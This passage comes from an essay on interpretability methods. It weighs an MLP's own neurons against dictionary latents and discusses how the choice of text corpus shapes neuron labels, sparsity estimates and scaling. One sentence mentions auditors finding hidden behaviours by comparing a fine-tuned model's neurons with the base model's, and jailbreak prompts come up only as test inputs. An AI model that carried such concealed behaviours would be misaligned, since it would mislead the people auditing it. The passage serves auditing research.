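Generated text would also complicate the crossed design. If a base model and a chat model each supply their own corpus, the text and the model change together. Using both corpora with each model would solve this. The researchers did so for the two Pythia models, but they reported only seed agreement, not how many latents the two corpora had in common.

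### Neurons instead of latents

Another way to avoid a dictionary corpus is to study the model's own neurons. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j$$

The activation *a<sub>j</sub>* depends on the input, but the vector *w<sub>j</sub>* is part of the model's weights, so two researchers with different corpora will study the same units. The pretraining text shaped these vectors, but the person interpreting the model doesn't choose that text.

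In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with these neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison doesn't require a dictionary or a way of matching latents.

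The labels still depend on text. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Looking at what the neuron adds to the output shows what the two cases share, but someone who tested only technical prompts could miss the biblical one.

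According to Cammarata, the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on the threshold researchers use for including weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The text in a sample determines which of these responses appear.

Researchers also use particular text to measure the share of neurons that a model needs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the most active neurons on each token in one Qwen model. When they kept 320 of 4,096 in the selected parts of each layer, the loss rose by only 2.9%. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents lie behind such results, and suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post gives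 no evidence that the findings fail on these kinds of text, but an auditor would most want to check them there.

Larger models raise a practical problem because they can need many more neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed on each token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, even though the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Neurons also cover only the MLP layers. Many of the dictionaries in this field are trained on the residual stream, which has no equivalent set of units built into the weights.

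If an auditor used neurons for the docket-number problem, the corpus would affect how the units were labelled but not which units were on the list. If a neuron responded to docket numbers, an auditor with only web pages might label it as a detector of serial numbers or leave it unlabelled. Another auditor could later run court opinions through the model and correct the label without retraining anything.
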